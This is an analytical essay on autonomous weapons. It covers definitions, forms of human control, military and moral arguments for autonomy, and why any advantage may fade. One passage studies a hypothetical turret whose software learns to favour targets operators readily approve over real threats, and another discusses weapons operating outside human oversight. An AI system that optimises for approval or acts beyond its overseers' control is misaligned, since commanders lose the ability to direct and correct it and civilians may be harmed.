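# Autonomous weapons without human control: lasting military advantage and national values

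## What autonomous weapons, human control and lasting advantage mean

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a human operator. Warships and air defence units have carried such weapons for decades, mostly to shoot down incoming missiles. Cheap drones and better image recognition now make it practical to use autonomous weapons to attack vehicles and people on land. This raises the questions of whether a state that lets weapons choose and attack targets without human control gains a lasting military advantage, and whether such weapons can serve the values the state says it defends. People who argue about these questions often mean different things by "autonomous", "control" and "advantage".

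### The definition and the quarrel over it

According to *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026), the most commonly cited definition of an autonomous weapon system comes from the US Department of Defense. Its *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines one as a weapon system that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The wording has barely changed since the first version in 2012. Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the new text drops "human" before "operator", but the directive also defines an operator as a person, so the meaning is the same.

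The directive distinguishes autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which are meant to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not, so a weapon that searches for any tank of a chosen model is not semi-autonomous. The directive does not cover mines, cyber tools or unarmed vehicles. It also excludes decision support systems, software that finds, ranks or proposes targets for people to approve, because they are not themselves weapons. The directive permits autonomous weapons, though most require senior review. Constantin (2026), in *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*, reported that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update to the directive.

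States have disagreed for more than a decade over how to define autonomous weapons, largely because the definition would determine which weapons a treaty could cover. They debate it in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. For some years, Britain used the word "autonomous" only for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and said it had no fully autonomous weapons and no plans for any. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, interpret this definition as designed to support the denial. Britain has since softened the definition.

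Delegations also disagreed over single words. *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025), written for the campaign group Reaching Critical Will, recorded that China, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Russia, Ukraine and the United States wanted to keep "lethal" in the name. Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Norway, Switzerland and others saw no need for it, since the laws of war do not classify weapons by lethality. Delegations also split over whether the definition should cover only weapons that "identify" their targets. Some took the word to mean recognising an object that matches a stored profile, while others took it to mean creating the profile, which would have excluded many existing weapons from the definition.

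On 4 September 2026, the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) agreed on a working description. It covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by their operator. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, told delegates that the test is what a system can do, not what its makers built it for, according to a United Nations transcript. The American directive instead describes semi-autonomous weapons by what they are *intended* to engage. If a drone's software can pick targets but its makers meant it to engage only targets picked by a person, the drone falls under the UN description, but its status under the American directive is less clear.

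Lundgren and Wood find this kind of definition too broad. Anti-radiation missiles, missile interceptors and even landmines fit the usual wording, and almost any weapon built to hit objects can also kill people, for instance with falling debris. They also object to narrow definitions. The philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard define an autonomous weapon as one that can change its own internal states, and perhaps its own rules, while it operates. Lundgren and Wood reply that no army could lawfully test and field such a weapon, so the definition settles the ethical argument in advance. Their objection is strong for weapons that rewrite their own rules, but Taddeo and Blanchard's definition doesn't require that ability.

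The September 2026 agreement also commits states to less than it appears to. Turkey stated for the record that the description creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct human control. Days later, at a preparatory session for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia said that each state should decide its own form of human control, and Austria called the outcome well below its expectations. In November, the conference gave the experts two more years to write an instrument and left open whether it will be binding, as News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported.

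### From ship defences to swarms

Most military drones are not autonomous weapons. A pilot who flies an explosive drone into a trench by video link makes every decision. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks a truck on the screen, and software steers the drone through the last stretch of flight, even if jamming (radio interference) has cut the link. Under the directive, this is semi-autonomous because a person chose the truck. So is a homing missile that locks on only after launch, provided crews fire it so that its seeker will probably find only the targets they selected. A missile's category can therefore depend on how crews use it as well as on its design.

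Phalanx is a radar-directed gun on warships, and Patriot is a ground-based battery that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. Both have an automatic mode in which the computer detects an incoming object, classifies it and fires unless the crew intervenes. Under the directive, a weapon that works this way is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon.

The Israeli Harpy operates largely without human supervision. A crew launches it towards an area, where it circles until it detects a transmitting radar and then dives onto it. The crew chooses the type of target and the area, but not the specific radar or the time of the strike. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) describes not knowing exactly what a weapon will strike, or when and where, as a general consequence of autonomy. The Harpy is decades old, so this uncertainty does not depend on modern AI.

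Swarms, at the far end, are groups of drones that share sensor data and divide the work among themselves. By the directive's wording, a swarm is semi-autonomous if a commander selects one tank column and the drones decide only which of them hits which tank. It is autonomous if the commander orders it to destroy any armour in a district.

The danger a weapon poses depends on its targets and surroundings as well as its degree of autonomy. Phalanx fires without approval, but at objects flying towards a ship, usually over open sea. A swarm over a town has the same formal autonomy but can make many more kinds of mistake. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft, therefore proposed limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks.

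### Three meanings of "outside human control"

Soldiers and lawyers usually describe human involvement in terms of a "loop", the cycle from finding a target to striking it. A human *in* the loop must approve each attack, while a human *on* the loop can only stop one. With humans *out* of the loop, nobody approves attacks or can stop them. The Pentagon has begun to consider moving from the first arrangement towards the second in its targeting doctrine. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story of June 2026, quoted a revision of the doctrine that envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

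The loop describes who can start or stop a weapon's actions, but not whether that person understands what is happening or whether the weapon is doing what anyone wanted. "Outside human control" can mean that any of these is missing, and a weapon can be outside control in one sense but not in the others.

It can mean that no person approves each attack. Picture a ship's gun in automatic mode, with a slow drone approaching. The crew watches the track for a minute or more and could order the gun to hold fire. Nobody approves the shot, the gun fires, and it destroys the object the captain wanted destroyed. (Against a supersonic missile the crew would have a few seconds, and its power to intervene would be mostly nominal.)

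"Without human control" can mean that people cannot follow or stop the weapon in practice. Suppose a pilot locks a drone onto a truck, and jamming then cuts the link. A person approved the attack and the drone hits the right truck, but nobody could watch the drone or call it back during the last part of its flight. A related problem arises when software proposes targets faster than its users can check them, even though a person formally approves every one.

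A lack of human control can also mean that the weapon pursues something its commanders did not intend. Suppose a guard turret needs approval for every shot, and its makers trained its software on how often operators accept its proposals. The software may come to favour targets that operators readily accept over those that most threaten the base. A person approves each shot and can switch the turret off at any time, but the system is optimising for the wrong thing. This is a failure of *alignment*, AI researchers' term for the match between what a system does and what the people responsible for it intend. Not every mistaken attack is an alignment failure. The directive's broader term, "unintended engagement", covers any use of force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to attack, whether the cause is a decoy, a coding error or a confused operator. The Patriot batteries' shooting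 down of allied aircraft in 2003 belongs in this broader category.

A rule against one of these conditions may not cover the others. The December 2025 draft would ban weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit. It also calls for a way to deactivate weapons in time and a bar on significant changes to their mission without human intervention, but it does not call for a person to approve each attack. Many campaigners and scholars have preferred the phrase "meaningful human control", which means that a person knows enough about an attack, and has enough influence over it, to be answerable for it. The UN group replaced that phrase with "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Hepworth and colleagues would go further and speak of human *command*, in which people set the purpose and the limits and leave the execution to the machine, as a general does with subordinates. The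 comparison is imperfect because a general can hold a subordinate responsible, but not a machine.

### Winning a fight, a campaign and a war

A drone that still reaches a target truck after jamming has cut its link to the operator wins an engagement. To win a campaign, an army needs many such successes, plus the troops, supplies and planning to use them to hold ground or keep a port open. Achieving a political aim also depends on what the enemy government, its allies and its population will accept. American forces won most of their battles in Vietnam, but the war ended with the North governing the whole country. A drone's hit rate is good evidence about engagements, but it takes several more steps of argument to draw conclusions from it about who wins wars.

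An advantage at any of these levels may also be brief. The enemy can answer a new weapon with countermeasures such as decoys, nets and interceptors, or it can copy the weapon. Scholars call the spread of a technology to other states and groups *diffusion*. An army that copies a weapon also needs the money to buy it in quantity and the ability to reorganise itself around it, which together make up its *adoption capacity*. An advantage counts as lasting if it survives copying and countermeasures and helps the state reach its political aims. One weapon might stay hard to copy for years. Or rivals might copy every version within months while the same state keeps fielding the next one first. In that second case, the advantage probably owes more to the state's industry and organisation than to autonomy.

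### Values and the laws of war

What a weapon does in battle can uphold or violate a state's values, and the laws of war set the minimum standard. *Distinction* forbids attacks on civilians. *Proportionality* forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the military gain. Attackers must also take feasible precautions to spare civilians.

How hard these rules are for a machine to follow depends heavily on the target. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), separates objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, from objects that are military only through their use. A bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be back in civilian use by the time a weapon strikes it. People are harder still to classify, because a soldier who surrenders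 or is wounded gains protection at once. The ICRC therefore wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to allow others to target only objects that are military by nature. Proportionality is difficult for a different reason. The value of destroying a radar depends on the commander's plan, which the weapon's sensors cannot detect. A person can judge that value before launch, but the judgement holds only while circumstances stay roughly as that person expected.

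Values also depend on who is held responsible for an attack. The December 2025 draft states the principle that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines", but it does not specify which officer, programmer or minister a court should blame when each acted reasonably and the weapon killed the wrong people.

Finally, owning such weapons may change the state, even if it never misuses them in war. A government that can fight with fewer soldiers needs the cooperation of fewer citizens. The ICRC warns that autonomous weapons built to attack people could come to be used in policing and internal security, where human rights law permits force only as a last resort.

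There are four positions in the debate. Some hold that democracies need autonomous weapons because their rivals will build them, and a force that waits for human approval will lose to one that does not. Others expect rivals to copy and counter these weapons too quickly for any state to gain a lasting advantage. A third group argues that weapons beyond human control cannot defend democratic values, even if they win battles, because they leave no one accountable for the use of force. A fourth group would let weapons select targets, but only if people set the type of target, the area and the time in advance and remain responsible for the result.

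## The case that democracies need autonomous weapons

The people who want democracies to build autonomous weapons are mostly soldiers, officials and defence analysts, and their military argument usually starts with the war in Ukraine. They also argue that a government wrongs its citizens if it sends them to war without the best weapons it could have built. This moral claim depends on the military argument, since a state would hardly owe its soldiers a weapon that gave them little advantage.

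### How autonomy could win battles

A remotely piloted drone needs one radio signal to carry the pilot's commands and another to send video back. As the drone approaches its target, it moves away from its pilot and towards any jammer protecting the target, so the pilot's signal weakens while the interference grows. An autonomous drone avoids this problem because it needs no link after launch. In *Autonomous weapons are the moral choice*, an Atlantic Council essay, Hammes (2023) called full autonomy the logical conclusion of the contest between drones and jammers. Ukrainian crews were already flying lower and looking for gaps in Russian jamming, while engineers added more autonomy to existing drones.

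The retired American general David Petraeus and his co-author Flanagan reported in *The Autonomous Battlefield* (2026), an essay in Foreign Affairs, that Ukrainian operators now routinely launch drones knowing they will lose the link within minutes. Onboard software then continues the mission until it ends or the link returns. Petraeus and Flanagan expect this to develop into "autonomy from launch", in which machines adapt to events from the start of a mission, within limits a commander has set. People would watch, and could redirect or abort the mission while communications held.

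Autonomy could also make an army faster. After a sensor detects a target, staff officers prepare options, a commander chooses one, subordinates pass on the order and a pilot carries it out. Petraeus and Flanagan expect networked machines to shorten these steps, so that an army can hit targets that are exposed only briefly. In *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, Deptula (2023), a retired US Air Force general, argues that the side that moves faster through the "kill chain", from finding a target to assessing the damage, will finish the war sooner, with fewer deaths on both sides.

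The need for speed is clearest in defence. Defence in Depth's *AI in defence of uncertainty* (2019) pointed out that some defensive systems work at close to the speed of light and would be too slow to be effective if a person had to intervene. It predicted that autonomy would spread from these systems to other weapons, because there is no firm definition of a defensive weapon. Keeping a person in the loop may not help much if that person cannot keep up. In *Beyond Belief* (2024), US Army War College professors Hill and Gerras expect fast, complex operations to overwhelm human decision-makers, who will then resort to risky shortcuts. They quote Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force: "If the human is in the loop, you will lose."

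Supporters also claim that autonomy would let one person direct many weapons. Today, each explosive drone usually needs its own pilot for the whole flight. Hammes argues that autonomy is the only practical way to use thousands of drones at once. Petraeus and Flanagan describe an assault near Kharkiv in December 2024, in which a Ukrainian brigade reportedly used only uncrewed systems. Ground vehicles laid and cleared mines and fired on Russian positions, while drones watched and bombed from above. No soldier was exposed in the initial attack, and infantry later took the ground. But pilots in separate places had to watch shared video feeds and time each move themselves. In an autonomous formation, the machines would coordinate their own moves.

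Finally, an army can afford to lose cheap machines in large numbers. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, has founded companies that develop drones for Ukraine's defence. He told Gardels (2026), in *The Warfare Of The Future Is Already Here*, that armies once had to choose between firing a lot of inaccurate artillery and a few expensive precision weapons. Cheap drones and sensors now offer both mass and accuracy. Schmidt expects armies to send robots in first to absorb fire and to send people in last. Deptula hopes cheap uncrewed aircraft will make up for the decline of the American combat fleet, and so deter attacks and help win wars.

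These advantages reinforce each other. A thousand cheap drones achieve little if jamming stops most of them, or if the army can find only a hundred pilots.

### Why the first army to work out the concepts might win

Petraeus and Flanagan argue that the advantage will go to the side that first develops concepts for using autonomous formations, and then redesigns its command structure, units and training to match. Commanders would do much of their work before the battle, translating their intent into instructions precise enough for software. A commander might authorise attacks on armoured vehicles moving through a defined corridor, but require human confirmation for any target within 500 metres of a hospital or school. The instructions would also cover time limits, reasons to abort, and what to do in unforeseen conditions. People would still decide when to escalate, how to deal with the population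 and whether a strike serves the political aim.

By this standard, Petraeus and Flanagan think the United States is doing badly. Its Replicator programme promised thousands of autonomous systems by mid-2025 but delivered hundreds, and at the time of their essay American forces had no joint doctrine for autonomous formations. Ukraine updates its drone software every two weeks, while NATO takes 15 to 20 months to revise its doctrine.

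Their proposal is more cautious than their warning that "the side that waits for human approval before acting will lose". A weapon that hunts only tanks, in one corridor, for a limited time, is close to what supporters of autonomy within human limits want. The essay is also a forecast, and they acknowledge that autonomy from launch exists only in "fledgling form". Thousands of drones can find and strike targets by themselves, but people remotely control millions more.

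Their historical examples are only partly relevant. American forces took years to find a workable approach to counterinsurgency in Vietnam and Afghanistan, which supports the claim that armies with the wrong concepts can lose wars. These cases are weaker evidence that the first army to find the right concept will keep an advantage, because the two sides were not competing to develop the same one. If doctrine and training make most of the difference, a well-organised army might also gain much of the advantage with drones that need a person's approval before they strike.

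### What Washington and London have done

The Pentagon has adopted much of this reasoning. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, to be led by a four-star officer, to speed up the adoption of autonomous and robotic systems across the armed forces. He said Ukraine's lesson is that a military needs a system built to adapt, "not that one type of drone wins wars" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). He wants a "high-low mix" of sophisticated weapons and large numbers of cheaper ones (Military Times, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*).

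The command is still a proposal. According to the National Law Review, the president can create it on his own authority, but the Senate must confirm its commander, and the budget and purchasing powers Hegseth described may need legislation. A Senate committee has proposed a similar command with narrower purchasing powers.

Hegseth gave the preparations to Project Agincourt, a one-year effort under Owen West, who had been running the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL. The project is meant to bring soldiers and engineers together and move spending decisions closer to frontline units. "The goal is not a particular drone," the two men wrote in a letter of 19 October, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Competitions, exercises and combat performance would determine which systems the Pentagon buys in quantity.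 *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that their memo of 30 November set a deadline of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander and 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating.

West and Strasiser do claim that the advantage will last. In a message to industry quoted in The Ritz Herald's *Project Agincourt Outlines Path for New Autonomous Warfare Command and Industry Role*, they promised "a new generational advantage" from adapting faster than adversaries. They expect this speed to come from an American lead in "super intelligence" and from the quality of American non-commissioned officers. An army could gain that kind of advantage with piloted drones too. The memo gives the command's mission as building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", which includes drones flown by people. The new command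 is therefore good evidence that the Pentagon believes in cheap uncrewed weapons, but weaker evidence that it wants machines to choose targets.

Hegseth named the project after the Battle of Agincourt, where an outnumbered English army with longbows defeated the French in 1415, though Vincent noted that France later won the Hundred Years' War.

In May 2026, Britain's armed forces minister, Al Carns, told the Financial Times that there must be a human in the loop, but that Britain must be able to remove the human "when required, because our adversaries won't care". The newspaper's article *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* also reported that some officials want human involvement to become optional. Since 2022, British policy has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Carns said his view was consistent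 with that policy and that Britain would stick to its rules.

Carns's reasoning leaves out a step. If an adversary removes human approval, that does not by itself show that doing so helps the adversary. Its weapons might waste ammunition on decoys or hit its own troops. The argument needs the claimed gains in speed, numbers and resistance to jamming to be real, and to be larger than the cost of such mistakes. (Whether restraint can survive when rivals refuse it is a separate question.)

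### The moral argument

Supporters also argue that democracies have a duty to develop autonomous weapons, partly because a state owes its soldiers protection. In 2010, the philosopher Bradley Strawser defended remotely piloted drones with a "principle of unnecessary risk", which holds that a state fighting a just war should not expose its soldiers to lethal risk that it could avoid without a significant loss of capability. Strawser thought that the objections to autonomous weapons outweighed this principle. Riesen (2022) disagrees in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, published on the American Philosophical Association's blog. He extends the principle to psychological and moral risks, such as trauma and the guilt of having killed wrongly. A drone pilot in Nevada faces almost no lethal risk but may face considerable psychological and moral risk. Riesen concludes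 that a state has strong moral reasons to use an autonomous weapon that follows the laws of war as reliably as the average weapon with a human in the loop.

To show that moral risk matters in itself, Riesen imagines a strike on three terrorists that would also kill three civilians. The decision falls either to one commander or to a panel of eleven people voting blind, and either would wrongly approve the strike. Riesen prefers the panel because he thinks the badness of culpability, like that of pain, rises faster than its amount. If it rose with the square of the amount, for example, splitting one unit of blame equally among eleven people would make the total badness 11 × (1/11)², or one eleventh of what it would be if the commander bore all the blame. He believes autonomous weapons would similarly spread blame from young soldiers to senior commanders, manufacturers and regulators.

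This argument is weak because blame also affects how people behave. Riesen concedes that a drone pilot who feels less responsible might kill unjustly more often, but says that this cannot happen to a machine. The people who build and use the machine could still become less careful. An engineer who carries a thousandth of the blame for a civilian's death has less reason to delay a product for another month of tests.

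Supporters also argue that machines do not act from fear, anger or revenge. Deptula adds that hunger, stress and lack of sleep also distort human judgement. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* credits the roboticist Ronald Arkin with the most compelling version of this argument, which is that people often commit war crimes, so a machine only has to be morally better than the average soldier, not perfect. A frightened soldier may shoot a civilian who carries a gun for protection, but a robot can hold its fire because an army can accept losing it. Riesen cites John Canning's proposal for a machine that would target weapons instead of the people holding them.

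However, officials and officers planned many atrocities calmly, and a machine that feels no rage will also feel no reluctance to carry out a criminal order. *Crimes of Dispassion* objects to the premise on similar grounds and treats systematic, unemotional killing as a moral danger in itself. The argument from emotion is therefore most persuasive for a state whose orders are lawful and whose main problem is soldiers who disobey them.

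The last premise is that defeat by an autocracy would destroy the values at stake. Deptula warns of defeat by "nations with radically different values and interests", and Hammes finds it hard to imagine anything more unethical than sending citizens to war without the weapons to win. Hammes limits his claim to major wars. He writes that the United States was right not to use autonomous weapons when it spent days or weeks tracking one suspect with a drone, and that this would still be right in such cases. He thinks this changes when thousands of drones are in the air and a country is fighting for survival.

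This premise is strongest for a country in Ukraine's position and much weaker in a war that a democracy chooses to fight, where defeat would leave its institutions intact. Critics add that safer wars are easier to start. Riesen replies that the same is true of any technology that protects soldiers, and that nobody has shown autonomous weapons to be worse. That is a fair answer to someone who accepts piloted drones, but it does not show that the effect is small.

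Hill and Gerras argue that moral objections have a "dismal record" of stopping the development of terrible weapons. They expect Russia and China to be especially motivated to develop autonomous weapons because their working-age populations are shrinking, they fear falling behind the United States, and machines, unlike officers, do not stage coups. Hammes likewise says that the medieval papal ban on crossbows and the 1922 naval treaty only briefly slowed the weapons they covered.

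The history of the submarine mostly supports advocates of autonomous weapons. Emery, in *Historical and Contemporary Reflections on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, recounts that the laws of naval war required a warship's crew to pick up survivors from an enemy vessel it had sunk, but a submarine crew that did so exposed itself to attack. States did not ban submarines in advance, and the rules changed to fit the weapon. But Bell (2025), in a paper for a US Army War College fellowship, studied submarine warfare along with landmines and drone strikes, and took it as a warning that unchecked technology can erode ethical and legal principles. States also agreed to ban blinding lasers before any army had used them widely, although those lasers were never likely to decide a war.

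Moral concerns have usually not limited weapons development, but this history can only support a prediction about whether they will. Hill and Gerras conclude that moral concerns *should* not limit development, which does not follow without the further premise that falling behind would be worse.

### Which benefits need a machine to choose the target?

Several of these benefits come from removing the crew or from better guidance, and a state could have them while people still chose the targets. Resistance to jamming is an example. If the pilot sees the target before the link fails, terminal guidance can complete the attack. If the target is fixed, such as a refinery or a bridge, the drone needs only a way to navigate without satellites. A drone that trails a fibre-optic cable has no radio link to jam. The machine has to choose the target itself only when the link fails before anyone has seen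 the target, and the target moves or its position is unknown, as in a search for mobile missile launchers far behind the front.

Speed requires machines to choose targets mainly in defence against missiles and drones, which navies and air defence units have practised for decades. Letting machines choose targets may also be feasible in air combat. Chapa (2025), in *Christianity National Security 2024*, points out that American aircrews have long been able to identify enemy aircraft electronically beyond visual range. In ground attacks, much of the delay that Petraeus and Flanagan describe comes from staff work and passing on orders. Decision support systems and better communications could shorten both while leaving final approval to a person.

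It is harder to use many weapons at once without letting machines choose the targets, but approving a strike takes less time than flying a drone. If a thousand drones reach their targets over ten minutes and each approval takes 30 seconds, fifty people could approve every strike, compared with a thousand pilots if each drone needs its own. Thirty seconds may be too short for careful judgement, and human approval works only if the communication links hold. The military case for letting machines choose targets is therefore strongest when an army attacks many moving targets at once through heavy jamming, and weaker when the target is a single truck on a road near the front.

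Taking the crew out of a vehicle is mostly enough to keep soldiers out of danger. Ukrainian and Russian drone pilots work close enough to the front for the enemy to hunt them. Autonomy would let an army use fewer pilots or move them back, but so would longer-range links. Riesen accepts that his argument about holding fire applies equally to remotely controlled machines. Letting the machine choose does add some moral benefit, because a pilot who is far from danger can still be tired or vengeful.

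Some of the evidence that supporters offer is about precision rather than autonomy. Schmidt said that the small drones he had seen used in Ukraine caused minimal collateral damage, but he was describing drones "in the hands of trained operators". Deptula recalls that when he commanded the force patrolling northern Iraq's no-fly zone, he ordered attacks with bombs that contained no explosive, because the Iraqi army had placed its air defences beside protected sites. Those attacks spared civilians, but people had chosen the targets. Deptula also argues that autonomous weapons cannot be indiscriminate because, by definition, they select their targets. But a weapon can select the wrong target. Hammes counts the ordinary landmine as essentially autonomous, and a landmine will explode under anyone heavy enough to set it off, whether soldier or civilian.

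### Soldiers' safety and civilians' risk

The duty to protect soldiers does not, on its own, justify shifting danger to civilians. Imagine an army that wants to destroy a radar in a village. An infantry raid would probably kill four soldiers and one civilian, while an autonomous weapon would kill three civilians and no soldiers. Riesen's argument applies only to weapons that follow the laws of war as well as human-controlled ones do, so it does not support using the autonomous weapon here. If a piloted drone could destroy the radar and kill one civilian and no soldiers, it would be better than both. A piloted drone is usually a more relevant comparison for autonomous weapons than the frightened infantry or unguided artillery that supporters often choose.

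Just war theory leaves some room for soldiers' safety. The Gospel Coalition's *Christians Should Ban Killer Robots* cites Charles Guthrie and Michael Quinlan's standard that an attacker must minimise the risk to noncombatants as far as is reasonable without "gravely endangering the legitimate military purpose". An army could perhaps appeal to this exception if taking more care would lose it half a battalion, but not if it would lose only a few cheap drones. Autonomous weapons may therefore raise the standard of care that an army owes to civilians, because it no longer has to weigh its own soldiers' lives against theirs. Riesen similarly suggests that we might demand less collateral damage from machines.

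Hammes and Deptula also reply that a quick victory would save civilians, and Hammes points to the murders and kidnappings of Ukrainians by Russian forces. If an autonomous weapon kills a few more bystanders in each attack but frees an occupied city a year earlier, it may save many lives overall. This could be a good reason to use such a weapon, but only if autonomy shortens the war. If both sides have similar weapons, the war may last just as long, with more civilians killed in each attack.

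## The case that the advantage will not last

People who doubt that autonomous weapons will give any state a lasting advantage mostly accept that the weapons could win battles. But they expect enemies to counter the weapons or soon copy them, because much of the technology comes from civilian industry. They also point out that the first army to get a new technology is often not the one that learns to use it best.

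### Why commercial technology spreads quickly

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), the political scientist Michael Horowitz compared railways with stealth aircraft to explain how a military lead in AI could fade. Railways let nineteenth-century armies mass troops faster than before. But merchants also wanted fast freight, so companies laid dense networks in many countries and no state could keep a lead for long. Stealth aircraft had no civilian market, and they were so expensive and complicated that few states could copy them. Horowitz concluded that commercial demand spreads a technology faster and so shrinks the first-mover advantage, the benefit of having the technology before anyone else.

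Commerce spreads technology because companies sell their products abroad and foreign companies imitate whatever is profitable. A government can then turn to domestic firms that have already mastered the technology for civilian use. AI developers also give some of their work away, as Google did in 2015 with its machine-learning software TensorFlow.

Autonomy may spread especially fast because it is largely software. Horowitz gives the example of the MQ-9 Reaper, a large American drone with a remote pilot, an autonomous version of which could look identical from the outside. Training the software might take a lot of computing power, but running it takes far less. A state that already has suitable drones might therefore need only the software.

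A weapon's effect can also change once rivals copy it. The machine gun helped attackers when only they had it, but once both sides had it, along with barbed wire, it helped produce the trench stalemate of the First World War. Horowitz expects armies to compete on quantity if none can stay ahead in the quality of its AI.

Horowitz was not certain that military AI would spread this way, because he thought some of the most important uses might have no civilian counterpart. A military swarm has to reorganise itself when the enemy shoots down some of its drones, which a commercial swarm may never need to do. Software that coordinates a whole battle has few commercial equivalents, and military systems need more protection against hacking and false signals. If these capabilities matter most, the United States, China and perhaps Russia could keep a lead over everyone else, though not necessarily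 over each other.

Horowitz, who has since served in the Pentagon, now describes an era of "precise mass". He said on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Are We Ready?* that commercial manufacturing, AI and fifty-year-old guidance technology now let almost any country, and some militant groups, strike precisely. The Houthis in Yemen fired drones costing about $20,000 each at American ships, which shot them down with missiles costing $2 million each. Horowitz still thinks first movers gain most from weapons that are expensive, complicated and purely military.

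The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted only four years. *The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage* (Brow 2017), a thesis by a US Air Force officer, compares it with Britain's short lead over Germany in early-warning radar and the long American lead in stealth. The thesis examines the political context, each state's industry and resources, its ability to keep secrets, and how well it integrated the technology into its forces. How long a lead lasts also depends on the rival. The Soviet Union had strong reasons to copy the bomb and used spies to do it. The United States developed stealth against the Soviet Union but used it mostly against weaker opponents, starting with Iraq in 1991. Autonomous weapons might likewise give a rich state only a short advantage over China, even if its advantage over a militia lasted much longer.

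### Why the inventor may not benefit most

Horowitz's theory of adoption capacity treats money and organisation as separate obstacles to adopting a military technology. The money needed depends on what each unit costs and whether civilian products can supply the parts. The organisational obstacle depends on how far the technology disrupts what an armed force sees as its main task, and whether it threatens the standing of the force's elite, such as fighter pilots in an air force. Replacing crewed aircraft with swarms threatens far more careers than introducing software that sorts drone video.

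Leading militaries often find such changes hardest. Britain invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but its navy was the best in the world at using battleships. At first it wanted aircraft mainly to spot targets for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in the battleship, and they turned the carrier into a mobile airfield. Every country in Europe gained access to railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time in the mid-nineteenth century. Prussia was the first to work out how to combine them, and its rivals then reorganised to do the same.

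These cases support the claim by Petraeus and Flanagan that concepts and organisation matter more than machines. They give less support to the hope that the pioneer keeps its advantage, because other armies could observe and copy Prussian methods just as they could copy a rifle. But organisation can also be slow to copy. The Soviet navy tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed, and by 2018 the Chinese navy was only beginning to become competent at it after two decades of work.

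Jeffrey Ding, another political scientist, makes a similar argument about whole economies in *The Rise and Fall of Technological Leadership* (2024). The standard explanation of why great powers rise emphasises monopolising innovation in new, fast-growing industries. Ding instead emphasises *general-purpose technologies*, such as electricity, which many industries can use but which raise productivity only after they have spread widely. In *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of the book, Wellisz (2024) summarises Ding's finding that broad adoption across many sectors, rather than dominance of a few, determines which nations rise. By analogy, an army would gain more from having thousands of units that know how to use a good autonomous drone than from having the best one. But Ding's evidence is about economic growth, and a single type of weapon might spread much faster than electricity did.

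Biddle (2006), in *Military Power*, argues that how armies used their forces explains twentieth-century land warfare better than their technology or numbers. Since 1918, the most skilled armies have survived heavy firepower by dispersing, hiding, moving in small units while other troops suppress the enemy, and keeping reserves in depth. These methods, which Biddle calls the "modern system", greatly reduce the effect of new weapons, while armies that have not mastered them suffer more as weapons improve. A weapon that looks decisive against an unskilled army can therefore be much less effective against a skilled one. Biddle's theory covers conventional wars over territory, not guerrilla war, naval war or the bombing of cities. Drones that watch a battlefield all day may also make hiding harder than it was in the wars he studied.

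Biddle also found that opponents in land wars from 1956 to 1992 were, on average, less than three years apart in military technology. This suggests that armies rarely fight with a large technological advantage. It is weaker evidence about the value of such an advantage, because a government may give in without a war when it faces an enemy it cannot hope to defeat, and the average leaves out those cases.

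### Scharre on the end of American dominance

The most prominent recent statement of this position is Paul Scharre's Foreign Affairs essay *Losing the War of the Future* (2026), which includes the Biddle figure. Scharre, who works at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that the United States cannot regain the kind of technological dominance it once had in stealth and precision-guided weapons, because its rivals also have access to drones and AI.

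Low-cost drones need no special technology, so the ability to mass-produce them matters more than the ability to invent them. Ukraine makes four million drones a year, by Scharre's count, while the US Army is acquiring 50,000. The Pentagon plans to spend over $1 billion to produce 340,000 by 2027, and the army wants at least a million by 2028. But small military drones grew out of a hobbyist market that the Chinese company DJI dominates, and American-made alternatives cost far more.

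Cheap drones also strain defences. A Patriot missile costs about $4 million, while the Iranian-designed Shahed drone it may have to shoot down costs about $35,000, or perhaps only $7,000. The defender therefore spends 114 to 571 times as much as the attacker. Newer interceptors narrow this gap. The American Coyote costs around $125,000. The Merops costs around $15,000, which is less than the higher estimate for a Shahed but about twice the lower one.

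These ratios leave out the value of what the interceptor protects. A $4 million missile is worth firing to save a $300 million radar aircraft. The ratios matter most in a long war, when the defender may run out of missiles or money. Scharre estimates that the United States used about half of its Patriot missiles in the war with Iran, and that replacing them will take years.

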